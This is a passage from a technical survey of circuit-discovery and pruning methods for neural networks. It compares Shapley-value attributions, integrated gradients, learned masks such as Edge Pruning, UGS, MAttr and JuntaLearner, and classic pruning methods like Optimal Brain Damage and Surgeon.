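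They also used negative scores to repair models. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the filters that hurt accuracy most on a balanced test set raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In another experiment, removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate of an adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could adapt to it.

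### Larger models and smaller games

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight alternative sub-networks, called experts. They estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts on arithmetic, then removed some of them while the model solved school maths problems, of which it normally got about 65% right. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-value expert. Removing the top 40 brought accuracy to zero.

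With few enough components, no sampling is necessary. An attention head has three inputs: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these as three components and run each head in all eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs. If $S_{QK}$ is the head's score with clean queries and keys but corrupted values, and so on, the query's Shapley value is

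$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13\,[S_Q - S_\emptyset] + \tfrac16\,[S_{QK} - S_K] + \tfrac16\,[S_{QV} - S_V] + \tfrac13\,[S_{QKV} - S_{KV}].$$

The query comes first in two of the six orders and last in another two, hence the weights of a third.

This division fixes the double counting of queries and keys. In the earlier example with an attention score of 180, each gets 90 instead of 180. GIM's halved gradient makes the same correction. Saurez and colleagues use the resulting shares to weight the edges into each head, and found that queries dominate in name movers and keys in S-inhibition heads. But their score measures how far the head's own output points towards the right answer, not how the model's output changes. This makes it a doubtful measure for S-inhibition heads, which act largely through the name movers.

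Another way to cut the cost is to ignore large interactions. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, prunes heads by the score

$$\Delta(\{i\}) + \tfrac12\sum_{j \ne i}\Delta(\{i,j\}),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the interactions. This drops every set of three or more. For $3\max(A,B,F)$, the same truncation would give all three components zero, when their true Shapley values are 1.

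The dropped terms don't look small in Bouchaffra's data. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pairwise terms range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the only triple term he quotes is −5.4. Each of the 12 heads belongs to 11 pairs and 55 triples. If that triple is typical, the dropped triples would contribute about −99 to a head's score, compared with about 33 from the pairs.

Another problem is that Bouchaffra computes the score without ablating anything. He measures the entropy of the positions the heads attend to, which is roughly how unpredictable those positions are. For two heads, his general formula for $\Delta$ gives the negative of their shared information, but he uses the positive value. A head that duplicates others therefore scores higher, whereas its Shapley value for the same measure would be lower.

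Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38. The score is therefore somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove, but random choice sometimes did better when no more than about 12% of heads were removed.

### Integrated gradients as a continuous relative

Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the integrated gradients used in EAP-IG correspond to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously. If we split each component's value into many small pieces and compute Shapley values for the pieces, a random order fills all the components at about the same rate. Nearly every order therefore follows the same straight line from the corrupted state to the clean one, and integrated gradients add up the slopes along that line.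 They turn every component down by the fraction $p$, whereas the Shapley value switches off a random fraction $p$ of the components.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for products of different components, such as $C\,D$, which is why EAP-IG's scores for the toy network equalled its Shapley values. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) discusses the conditions for agreement. Otherwise, they can differ. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with inputs of 5 and 1, integrated gradients give 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

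The gap can be much wider for backups. Suppose that in $3\max(A,B)$ the clean value of A is 1 and that of B is 0.9. A is larger all along the straight line, so integrated gradients give A the full 3 and B nothing. The Shapley values are 1.65 for A and 1.35 for B, because half of the orders remove A while B is still fully on. EAP-IG can find some backups that a single gradient misses, such as the one in Gong and colleagues' smooth example $q + (1-q)\,b$, where the average slope for the backup is 0.5. But it never evaluates the state in which the main component is off and the backup is at full strength.

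EAP-IG also differs from the Aumann–Shapley value because it blends the model's input, and later components recompute from there. Suppose one head in a chain copies a signal worth 1 and a second head passes it on to the output. EAP-IG scores each head 1, because the first head's gradient includes the route through the second, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. So EAP-IG shares out interactions between components that work in parallel, but it can count a contribution again at every layer the signal passes through.

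### Cost and damaged networks

Exact Shapley values for the heads of GPT-2 small would require about $2\times10^{43}$ ablated models. Sampling random orders is feasible but still slow. Each order takes 144 runs per prompt, as many as measuring every independent effect, and a single order gives a poor estimate. In the toy network, A scores either 0 or 3 in any one order, so its estimate still has a standard error of 0.15 after 100 orders. *Mechanist* (2026) recommends reporting the computation required and the approximation error with any such scores.

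A more basic objection is that most of the average is taken over networks that never occur in use. Half of the weight in a head's Shapley value in GPT-2 small falls on models with at least 72 other heads ablated. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about images, where integrated gradients use dimmer versions of a picture while Shapley values use patchworks of real and black pixels.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, on the IOI task, the 118 heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit works and −1.08 once it is gone. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two components, the other heads' Shapley value is the average of these contributions, about 0.18. That average doesn't describe the heads' effect in either situation, and it would make them seem to hardly matter.

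Aghilar and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that they set out to measure a model's behaviour under unusual interventions. That makes the score well defined, but it doesn't show that the score explains how the model normally works. Ghorbani and Zou's early stopping deals with the worst cases, since a network that has stopped working adds nothing to the average. One could also fix $p$ at a low value instead of averaging over all values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* lists this as a weighted Banzhaf value. At $p = 0.05$, about seven of the other 143 heads are missing at a time. The analyst then has to choose a context again, but the choice is a single number that others can vary.

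### Can one number separate redundancy from synergy?

An interaction score for each pair seems a natural way to recover what the Shapley value leaves out. The usual choice is the Shapley interaction index, which averages the pair's interaction over contexts. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) follows the standard reading of a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. These signs are the opposite of those for $I(i,j)$.

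Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single signed number can do this. Their proof uses the earlier parity example. When random values replace the removed inputs, the expected output is ½ unless all three inputs are present, so the interaction involves all three at once. A score that separates interactions by the number of inputs involved gives zero for every pair. The Shapley interaction index gives +¼ when the correct output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0, so its sign depends on the correct output rather than on how the inputs work together.

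The proof is weaker than it looks because Aghilar and colleagues apply the pair scores to the output but their own method to the prediction error. The Shapley interaction index of the reduction in error is +¼ in both cases, which correctly indicates synergy. They also say that the theorem covers functions like this one and is not a universal impossibility result.

Suppose a majority vote outputs 3 if at least two of P, Q and R are present, and 0 otherwise. When all three are present, P and Q are redundant, since removing either one leaves the output at 3 and removing both lowers it to 0. When R is absent, the output is 3 only if P and Q are both present. The Shapley interaction index for P and Q weights these two contexts equally, so their opposite effects cancel and the index is zero, the same as for two unrelated components.

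Aghilar and colleagues' uniqueness, redundancy and synergy scores for single components don't solve this either. P adds nothing alone, 3 with one other component and nothing with both, so it is scored as pure synergy. Their scores for pairs do work, because the largest synergy and the largest redundancy found in any context are recorded separately. For P and Q, both are 3.

They computed these pair scores for ten heads of the IOI circuit by running all 1,024 combinations.

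| Pairs of heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows fit these heads' roles in the known circuit. The name movers have sizeable scores of both kinds, which would partly cancel if combined into a single number.

Aghilar and colleagues also describe three heads, including name mover 9.9, as nearly invisible to ordinary patching. But their single-head score measures each head while the other nine are ablated, so it doesn't show what patching the intact model would find.

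Largest and smallest values are also harder to estimate than averages. A few hundred random orders give an unbiased estimate of a Shapley value, but a sample of contexts can easily miss the context where a component matters least. Aghilar and colleagues point out that incomplete sampling therefore makes components look more unique than they are. Noise similarly inflates the pair scores, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too large.

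## Learning a whole set of components at once

Researchers can also use an optimiser to select which ablated networks to test, rather than averaging over every removal order as the Shapley value does. They attach an adjustable switch to every component, train all the switches together by gradient descent, and keep the components whose switches end up on. Each switch's update depends on the current settings of all the others, so the method uses conditional effects without following a fixed removal order.

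### A trainable mask for each component

The switch is a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. Component $i$ passes on

$$z_i\,a_i + (1-z_i)\,a_i',$$

where $a_i$ is its own output and $a_i'$ is the replacement value. A mask of 1 keeps the component, and a mask of 0 ablates it. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D(z) + \lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the masked model's predictions and the intact model's, and $\lambda$ is a price for each component kept. At the end, masks above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

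In the toy network $3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E$, the gradient for A was $3(1-B)$. If the letters now stand for masks, this gradient is 0 when B is fully on and 3 when B is off, so A's apparent importance changes as B's mask changes during training.

In 2021, Steven Cao and colleagues introduced subnetwork probing, which learns such masks over a model's weights. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to whole heads and MLPs. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues described that version as worse than ACDC and moved the masks to individual edges. With edge masks, each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately, which takes more memory than a single running sum.

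Masks can get stuck at intermediate values, which don't correspond to an actual circuit. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask at random around a trainable setting, stretches the draw to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1, so that many draws end up exactly 0 or 1. Edge Pruning also replaces a fixed $\lambda$ with a target for the share of edges to remove, which rises during training. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, it needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

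### Sampling partial removals

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, started from the quantity that such gradients ought to estimate. Suppose each edge $k$ is in the circuit with probability $\theta_k$, independently of the others. Let $R$ be the random set of removed edges and $D(R)$ the resulting divergence from the intact model. Leaving the size penalty aside, raising $\theta_k$ lowers the expected divergence at the rate

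$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(R \cup \{k\}) - D(R \setminus \{k\})\big].$$

This is the conditional effect of edge $k$, averaged over random contexts. It resembles $E_i(p)$ from the previous section, except that every edge has its own removal probability, $1-\theta_k$. As training pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, the sampled contexts become closer to the final circuit.

Measuring this average separately for each edge would take far too many runs. Li and Janson's method, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), estimates it from random samples instead. The total change from removing an edge is the sum of the slopes as its mask moves between 0 and 1, so the slope at a random point in that range is an unbiased estimate of the whole change. UGS gives each edge a random partial mask with probability $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$ and otherwise sets the mask to 0 or 1. Every $\theta_k$ starts at about 0.73, so roughly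 a fifth of the edges have partial masks at first, and this share shrinks during training. The partial masks bias one another's estimates, but Li and Janson assume that this bias is small.

If the toy network's components started at the same value, A's expected effect would be $3(1-0.73) \approx 0.81$, whereas attribution patching gives it an effect of zero.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the full model. The smallest ACDC circuit that was about as faithful had more than twice as many edges, and the best ACDC circuit of about the same size had nearly twice the divergence. UGS took one to two hours on one GPU, similar to ACDC. It also outperformed Li and Janson's edge-level version of the older random masks on both tasks they tried, under all four ablation methods.

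Learning the whole circuit at once also lets the replacement values adapt to that circuit. In optimal ablation, each removed component outputs the constant that keeps the predictions closest to the intact model's. The best constant depends on which other components are removed, so a sequential search would have to refit the constants for every candidate removal. UGS can train the constants alongside the masks. At 1,000 edges on IOI, this gave a divergence 32% lower than replacing the removed parts with values from corrupted prompts did.

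### One ranking for every circuit size

A run with a size penalty returns one circuit, and a different size needs another run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, replaced the penalty with a budget that changes at every step. (Arora also led the study of circuits in the neuron basis cited earlier.) Their method, MAttr, gives each of the $n$ components a score $s_i$, initially zero, and repeats four steps:

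1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $n-1$.
2. Set each mask to $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the shift $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component partly ablated according to its mask, and measure the loss.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent.

A larger budget raises every mask value without changing the order, so each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. One run therefore ranks the components, and researchers can use that ranking to choose a circuit of any size.

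When components interact, requiring circuits to be nested can lower their total output. In the toy network, the best separate circuits of one to four components have outputs of 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 18. The highest total for a single ranking is 17, reached by A, E, C, D, B and A, C, D, E, B, and by the same rankings with A and B exchanged. These rankings all put one of the two interchangeable components first and the other last.

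In trained models, smaller circuits seem to be mostly contained in larger ones. Arora and colleagues used two older mask-learning methods to train separate masks at several sizes. On average, 97% of the smaller circuit's components also appeared in the larger one with one method, and 90% with the other.

After one step of plain gradient descent, MAttr's expected scores are a weighted version of integrated gradients, minus the average over all components. For the toy network, the scores before this subtraction are proportional to the Shapley values, which are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. Later updates differ because the masks then depend on earlier updates.

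On the MIB benchmark's secret test set, MAttr's edge circuits had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits produce much larger logit differences than the model does. MAttr trains for this, because its loss here is the negative of the logit difference. UGS instead trains circuits to match the model's predictions, so a score near 1 is about right for it. On the validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, MAttr's edge circuits scored 10.59 and those of UGS scored 0.96.

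Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness of CPR and add a measure called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output favours the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. MAttr's edge circuits averaged 0.83 on the validation tasks, below EAP-IG's 0.93.

MAttr also beat exact independent scores when the components were whole heads and MLPs. Its average CPR was 2.06. The average was 0.92 lower when components were ranked by exact noising scores, and 1.78 lower when they were ranked by exact denoising scores, which did about as well as a random order.

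### Removing sets and pinning witnesses

MAttr keeps the chosen components and ablates the rest. JuntaLearner does the reverse: it ablates the chosen components and looks for sets whose removal does the most damage. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, developed it partly to deal with backups. (Vaidyanathan also led *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the source of many of the interaction measurements above.)

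Let $M$ be a set of heads to corrupt, and $W$ a set of later heads held at the values they have in the intact run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the heads in $W$ witnesses. The score of the set is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a) - Y\big(a,\,M(a'),\,W(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. All other components recompute as usual. Averaging the score over many choices of $M$ and $W$ gives the witness-integrated set effect (WISE).

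The idea of a witness comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

Pinning works the same way on components that respond to a removal. In the earlier example, a head P adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron N cancels 0.7 of it. Removing P alone lowers the logit by 0.3, but removing it with N pinned at −0.7 lowers the logit by 1. Pinning doesn't help with A and B in the toy network. B's normal value is already 1, so removing A with B pinned there still doesn't change the output. That kind of redundancy shows up only when both are removed together, which is why WISE also averages over sets.

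In the IOI circuit, pinning changes which group of name movers has the larger joint effect. With no witnesses, the backup name movers have a joint effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate when the primaries are removed. With witnesses averaged in, the primaries score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Pinning can also hide real effects. Pinning the name movers, for example, blocks the S-inhibition heads' main route to the output.

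### How JuntaLearner trains

Measuring WISE for every head would take many sampled sets per head. JuntaLearner instead learns which sets are worth sampling:

1. Give every head an inclusion score $\theta_i$, initially zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the $k$ highest heads as the set to corrupt. Heads with high scores appear more often, but any head can appear.
3. Pin none, half or all of the later heads outside the set, depending on the chosen setting.
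4. Measure the damage for several such sets on the same prompts, and use gradients to raise the scores of heads that increase it.
5. Move to a smaller $k$ once the leading heads stop changing or the current size has used up its share of the steps.

The default sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

Before the method has learned anything, it draws sets at random. In the toy network, when these sets have four components, removing A does average damage of 2.25 given the other three removals, compared with 1 for E and 0.5 for C. In sets of one, the damage is 0 for A, 1 for E and 2 for C. Larger sets therefore shift the preference from components that depend on others to redundant ones.

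The final ranking doesn't use the inclusion scores. The optimiser, Adam, takes steps of about the same size whether a gradient is large or small, so a head with a big effect can end up level with one that has a small, steady effect. JuntaLearner ranks heads by their accumulated gradients instead:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \sum_t \mathrm{clip}\big(\hat g_{t,i},\,-3m_i,\,3m_i\big).$$

Here $\hat g_{t,i}$ is head $i$'s gradient at step $t$, after scaling that step's gradients to a common overall size, and $m_i$ is the typical size of the head's own gradients. The clipping stops one unusual set from deciding a head's rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe both adjustments as engineering choices that don't follow from the definition of WISE.

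They also say that the method avoids first-order approximations. This is true of the forward pass, which removes each set completely, but the gradient for each head is still a local slope, measured with the rest of the set removed.

### A near tie with exact independent scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested rankings of attention heads on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured the damage from removing a circuit $C$, which they call kill:

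$$\mathrm{Kill} = \frac{Y(\emptyset) - Y(C)}{Y(\emptyset) - Y(V)}.$$

This is 1 minus the completeness ratio from the first section. A third measure, net, is the kill score (capped at 1) minus the average damage that the same removal does to the model's other tasks. A circuit of general-purpose heads can therefore have a high kill score and a low net score.

Each figure in the table is an average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, with values above 1 counted as 1. "Worst" is the lowest value among the 15 combinations of model and task.

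| Ranking method | Mean kill | Mean faithfulness | Mean net | Worst kill | Worst faithfulness | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Exact independent effects, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
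| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Exact independent effects, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.11 |

Ranking heads by their exact independent effects does almost as well as the default JuntaLearner. The ranking scores 0.64 on kill and 0.47 on net, compared with 0.65 and 0.48 for JuntaLearner, and both score 0.59 on faithfulness. Using signed instead of absolute effects makes a far bigger difference, adding 0.08 to kill and 0.09 to faithfulness.

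The tuned version has a clearer lead, but the comparison favours it because exact scoring has no comparable settings to tune. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried 24 to 76 configurations of the tuned version for each combination of model and task, then reported the best one separately for each measure.

The case for JuntaLearner is stronger on the largest model. On Llama-3.1-8B, its default configuration beat all the attribution baselines on every measure when results were pooled over the five tasks. On the slowest task, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact scoring, because the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring.

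### Where sets helped and pinning hurt

To separate the effects of the settings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of their training runs. Training on shrinking sets did better than training on single heads on all three measures in all three models. They call this the clearest sign that sets matter. But each of the nine estimated differences was only 0.4 to 0.9 of its standard deviation, so the evidence is mostly that all nine were in the same direction.

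Starting with larger sets improved kill and net but slightly lowered faithfulness. This fits the toy network, where large sets make both A and B rank higher. Selecting both helps to destroy the behaviour but wastes a place in a small faithful circuit.

Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 it lowered kill by 1.8 standard deviations and faithfulness by 2.5, but raised net by 0.7. Qwen3 runs with pinned witnesses had the best net score on all five tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they didn't test this. The losses may come from blocked routes like the one from S-inhibition heads to name movers.

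The three default configurations pin no witnesses, so the reversal of the name-mover groups is a result about WISE, and pinning can't explain the default's scores in the table. Without witnesses, the learned ranking for IOI in GPT-2 small was also closer to the exact independent ranking than to the other two it was compared with, which fits the near tie.

In a single untuned run on the MIB tasks, whether JuntaLearner or MAttr did better depended on the measure. Across twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner did better on kill and net, while MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from circuits that outperformed the model. When 1 minus the distance between circuit and model was summed over the twelve combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0. But MAttr's faithfulness rose faster at small circuit sizes.

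### Why one of two redundant parts drops out

Training a whole set at once doesn't ensure that the circuit includes backups. Take A and B from the toy network, with masks $a$ and $b$. If the target is faithfulness, their part of the objective is

$$3(1-a)(1-b) + \lambda(a+b),$$

where the first term is the lost output. Keeping neither costs 3, keeping one costs $\lambda$ and keeping both costs $2\lambda$. The best choice is to keep exactly one whenever $\lambda$ is between 0 and 3, however small the penalty. Li and Janson give the general rule that an edge belongs in the circuit if its marginal contribution exceeds $\lambda$, and B's contribution is zero once A is in.

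Gradient descent also drives the two masks apart. They change at the rates

$$\dot a = 3(1-b) - \lambda, \qquad \dot b = 3(1-a) - \lambda,$$

and subtracting gives $\dot a - \dot b = 3(a-b)$. Any difference between the masks therefore grows exponentially until one reaches 1 and the other falls to 0. If they stayed exactly equal, both would settle at $1 - \lambda/3$, which is 0.9 for $\lambda = 0.3$, and rounding would keep both. But the random choice of prompts or masks is enough to upset that balance. Which component survives is then an accident of training, much as it is an accident of the order in ACDC.

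The best MAttr rankings of the toy network show that a budget has the same effect as a penalty. Training for damage, as JuntaLearner does, instead favours removing A and B together. But it needs to remove only one of C and D, since removing either destroys their joint contribution.

### What still depends on the path

Li and Janson start every edge at the same value because random starting values gave worse circuits that stayed too close to their starting point. MAttr and JuntaLearner also start with all scores equal. Equal starting values avoid favouring any component at the outset, but they don't remove the instability between A and B.

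**Random seed.** Arora and colleagues trained MAttr with three seeds, and its average CPR across all tasks barely changed. Individual tasks varied more. On one set of science questions in Llama, the main run scored 2.99 but the three seeds averaged 2.50. Chen, Jin and colleagues showed with repeated Edge Pruning runs that circuits with similar scores can still differ.

**Size schedule.** Drawing MAttr's budgets uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which makes small circuits come up more often, raised the average compactness of its edge circuits from 0.83 to 0.92 and lowered their CPR from 6.59 to 6.29. In the toy network, the same change raises the first-step scores of A and B from 1.5 to 2, lowers those of C and D from 1 to 0.67, and leaves E's at 1 (all before subtracting their average), because A and B matter most when little else remains. JuntaLearner's ranking adds up gradients from every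 set size, so the choice of sizes affects it in a similar way.

**Rounding.** In UGS, almost all the edges end up clearly in or out, so the threshold hardly matters. With the older random masks, Li and Janson found that many edges were still not clearly in or out after 10,000 batches. Training with all-or-nothing masks doesn't reliably fix this. When Arora and colleagues tried it with logarithmic budgets on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the CPR fell from 1.54 to 0.25, about the same as for a random order.

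## One-shot and step-by-step removal in network pruning

Engineers who prune a network want a smaller one that performs nearly as well, but they don't need to explain how it works. In one-shot pruning, they score every part of the intact network and delete the lowest-scoring parts together. In iterative pruning, they delete one part or a small batch, score the remaining parts again, and repeat until the network is small enough. One-shot pruning relies on independent effects, or estimates of them, while iterative pruning relies on conditional effects.

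Iterative pruning takes more computation than one-shot pruning. Suppose an engineer scores the 32 layers of a language model by removing each one in turn and running the model on some test text. One-shot pruning takes 32 evaluations, however many layers are removed. Removing eight layers iteratively, with the remaining layers rescored after each removal, takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 evaluations, about seven times as many. Some engineers also retrain the network between rounds, which adds further computation.

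### Second derivatives as interactions

The early theory concerned single weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), started from a Taylor expansion of the network's training error $E$. If each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots,$$

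where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ and the second derivatives $h_{ij}$ form a matrix called the Hessian. In a fully trained network the error is at a minimum, so the gradients are zero. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which means $\delta u_i = -u_i$. To second order, deleting a set $S$ of weights therefore raises the error by

$$\sum_{i\in S}\tfrac12 h_{ii}u_i^2 \;+ \sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}} h_{ij}\,u_i u_j.$$

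The first sum adds up the separate effects, so each term $h_{ij}u_iu_j$ in the second sum is the pairwise interaction $I(i,j)$, where the loss is the rise in error. Interactions among three or more weights appear only in the higher-order terms.

Optimal Brain Damage ignores the second sum to keep the computation practical. The Hessian of a network with 2,600 parameters has about 6.5 million entries, while computing only its diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The method scores each weight by its saliency, $h_{ii}u_i^2/2$. It deletes some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrains the network, recalculates the saliencies and repeats. It therefore ignores interactions within a batch of deletions, but the new scores can reflect the effects of earlier batches.

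Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters. Without retraining, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the method ignores interactions between weights, and $n$ deleted weights have $n$ saliencies but $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise interactions. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

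Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian $H$. In every problem they examined, its off-diagonal entries were large. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. The error increase from deleting weight $q$ and the best adjustment to all the weights are

$$L_q = \frac{u_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta u = -\frac{u_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,$$

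where $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The method deletes the weight with the smallest $L_q$, applies the adjustment and computes $H^{-1}$ again before choosing the next weight.

For example, two weights that do nearly the same job could both equal 1, with diagonal second derivatives of 1 and an off-diagonal second derivative of 0.9.

| Procedure | Loss from first weight | Loss from second weight | Sum |
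|---|---|---|---|
| Score both in the intact network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Delete the first, then measure the second | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Delete the first, adjust the second, then measure it | 0.095 | 1.805 | 1.9 |

Deleting both weights raises the error by 1.9. The sum of their separate scores is 0.9 lower because it leaves out the interaction between them. With Optimal Brain Surgeon, the first deletion raises the error much less, because the method increases the second weight from 1 to 1.9 to make up for most of the first weight's contribution.

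Retraining doesn't always repair a bad choice of which weight to delete. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Smallest magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the Optimal Brain Surgeon deletion left a network that could still compute XOR, and further training could not fix the other two. When they trained the network from different starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes selected a suitable weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

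The full method doesn't scale to current models, since the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. One workaround is to prune larger parts, because there are far fewer of them.

### Pruning attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a transformer that translated English into French. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half that reads the English sentence) made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it.

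When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance, they could remove only about 20% before quality suffered noticeably. If the effects of removing single heads had added up, the model could have done without nearly all of its encoder heads. They could remove about 40% of the heads from BERT, a language model that they tested on a sentence-comparison task. Performance fell sharply beyond those points. As with A and B in the toy network, the models needed some of the heads that could be removed individually once others were gone.

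The importance score was

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}\right|,$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss and the average runs over examples. This is the attribution patching formula with zero as the replacement value, except that it takes absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different examples can't cancel. It entered circuit discovery when Conmy and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for ACDC, under the name HISP. Removing heads in order of this estimate also worked better than removing them in order of their measured independent effects, much as gradient-based scores later beat exact ones in some circuit experiments.

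### Removing whole layers

Recent work on language models often removes whole blocks, each made up of an attention layer and the MLP that follows it. This is easy because a block only adds to the residual stream, so when one is removed, the stream passes unchanged to the next block.

The loss from removing several blocks together generally doesn't equal the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, because each removal changes the input to every later block. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, give an extreme example from Llama-3-8B. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better, on three collections of text.

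| Text | Intact model | First set removed | First set and more removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 5.54 | 188.01 | 24.39 |
| C4 | 8.80 | 147.25 | 35.53 |
| FineWeb | 7.72 | 70.46 | 26.24 |

The second set contains the entire first set plus additional parts, yet removing it does much less damage. Once the first set is removed, leaving in the additional parts makes the model's predictions worse, so their conditional effect is negative. No method that adds up non-negative scores could predict this. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit were also harmful once the circuit was removed.

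Separate scores do predict the effect of small removals. Sieberling and colleagues removed random sets of two, four and six blocks from the same model and compared the resulting perplexity with the average perplexity from removing each block alone. The two were strongly related for sets of two, but less so as the sets grew. Le Cun and colleagues had seen the same pattern when removing weights.

Sieberling and colleagues' method, EvoPress, searches over complete sets of removals. It starts with a set of the required size and makes several copies, each of which restores one or more removed parts and removes the same number of others. It keeps the best copy if that beats the current set, then repeats. Unlike iterative pruning, it can undo an earlier removal. In one test small enough to check exhaustively, it found the best of 8,008 possible sets after evaluating 56 models.

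Their comparison on Llama-2-7B includes all three approaches. Shortened Llama scores each block once, using the model's perplexity with only that block removed. SLEB removes blocks step by step. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, which is 5.12 for the intact model.

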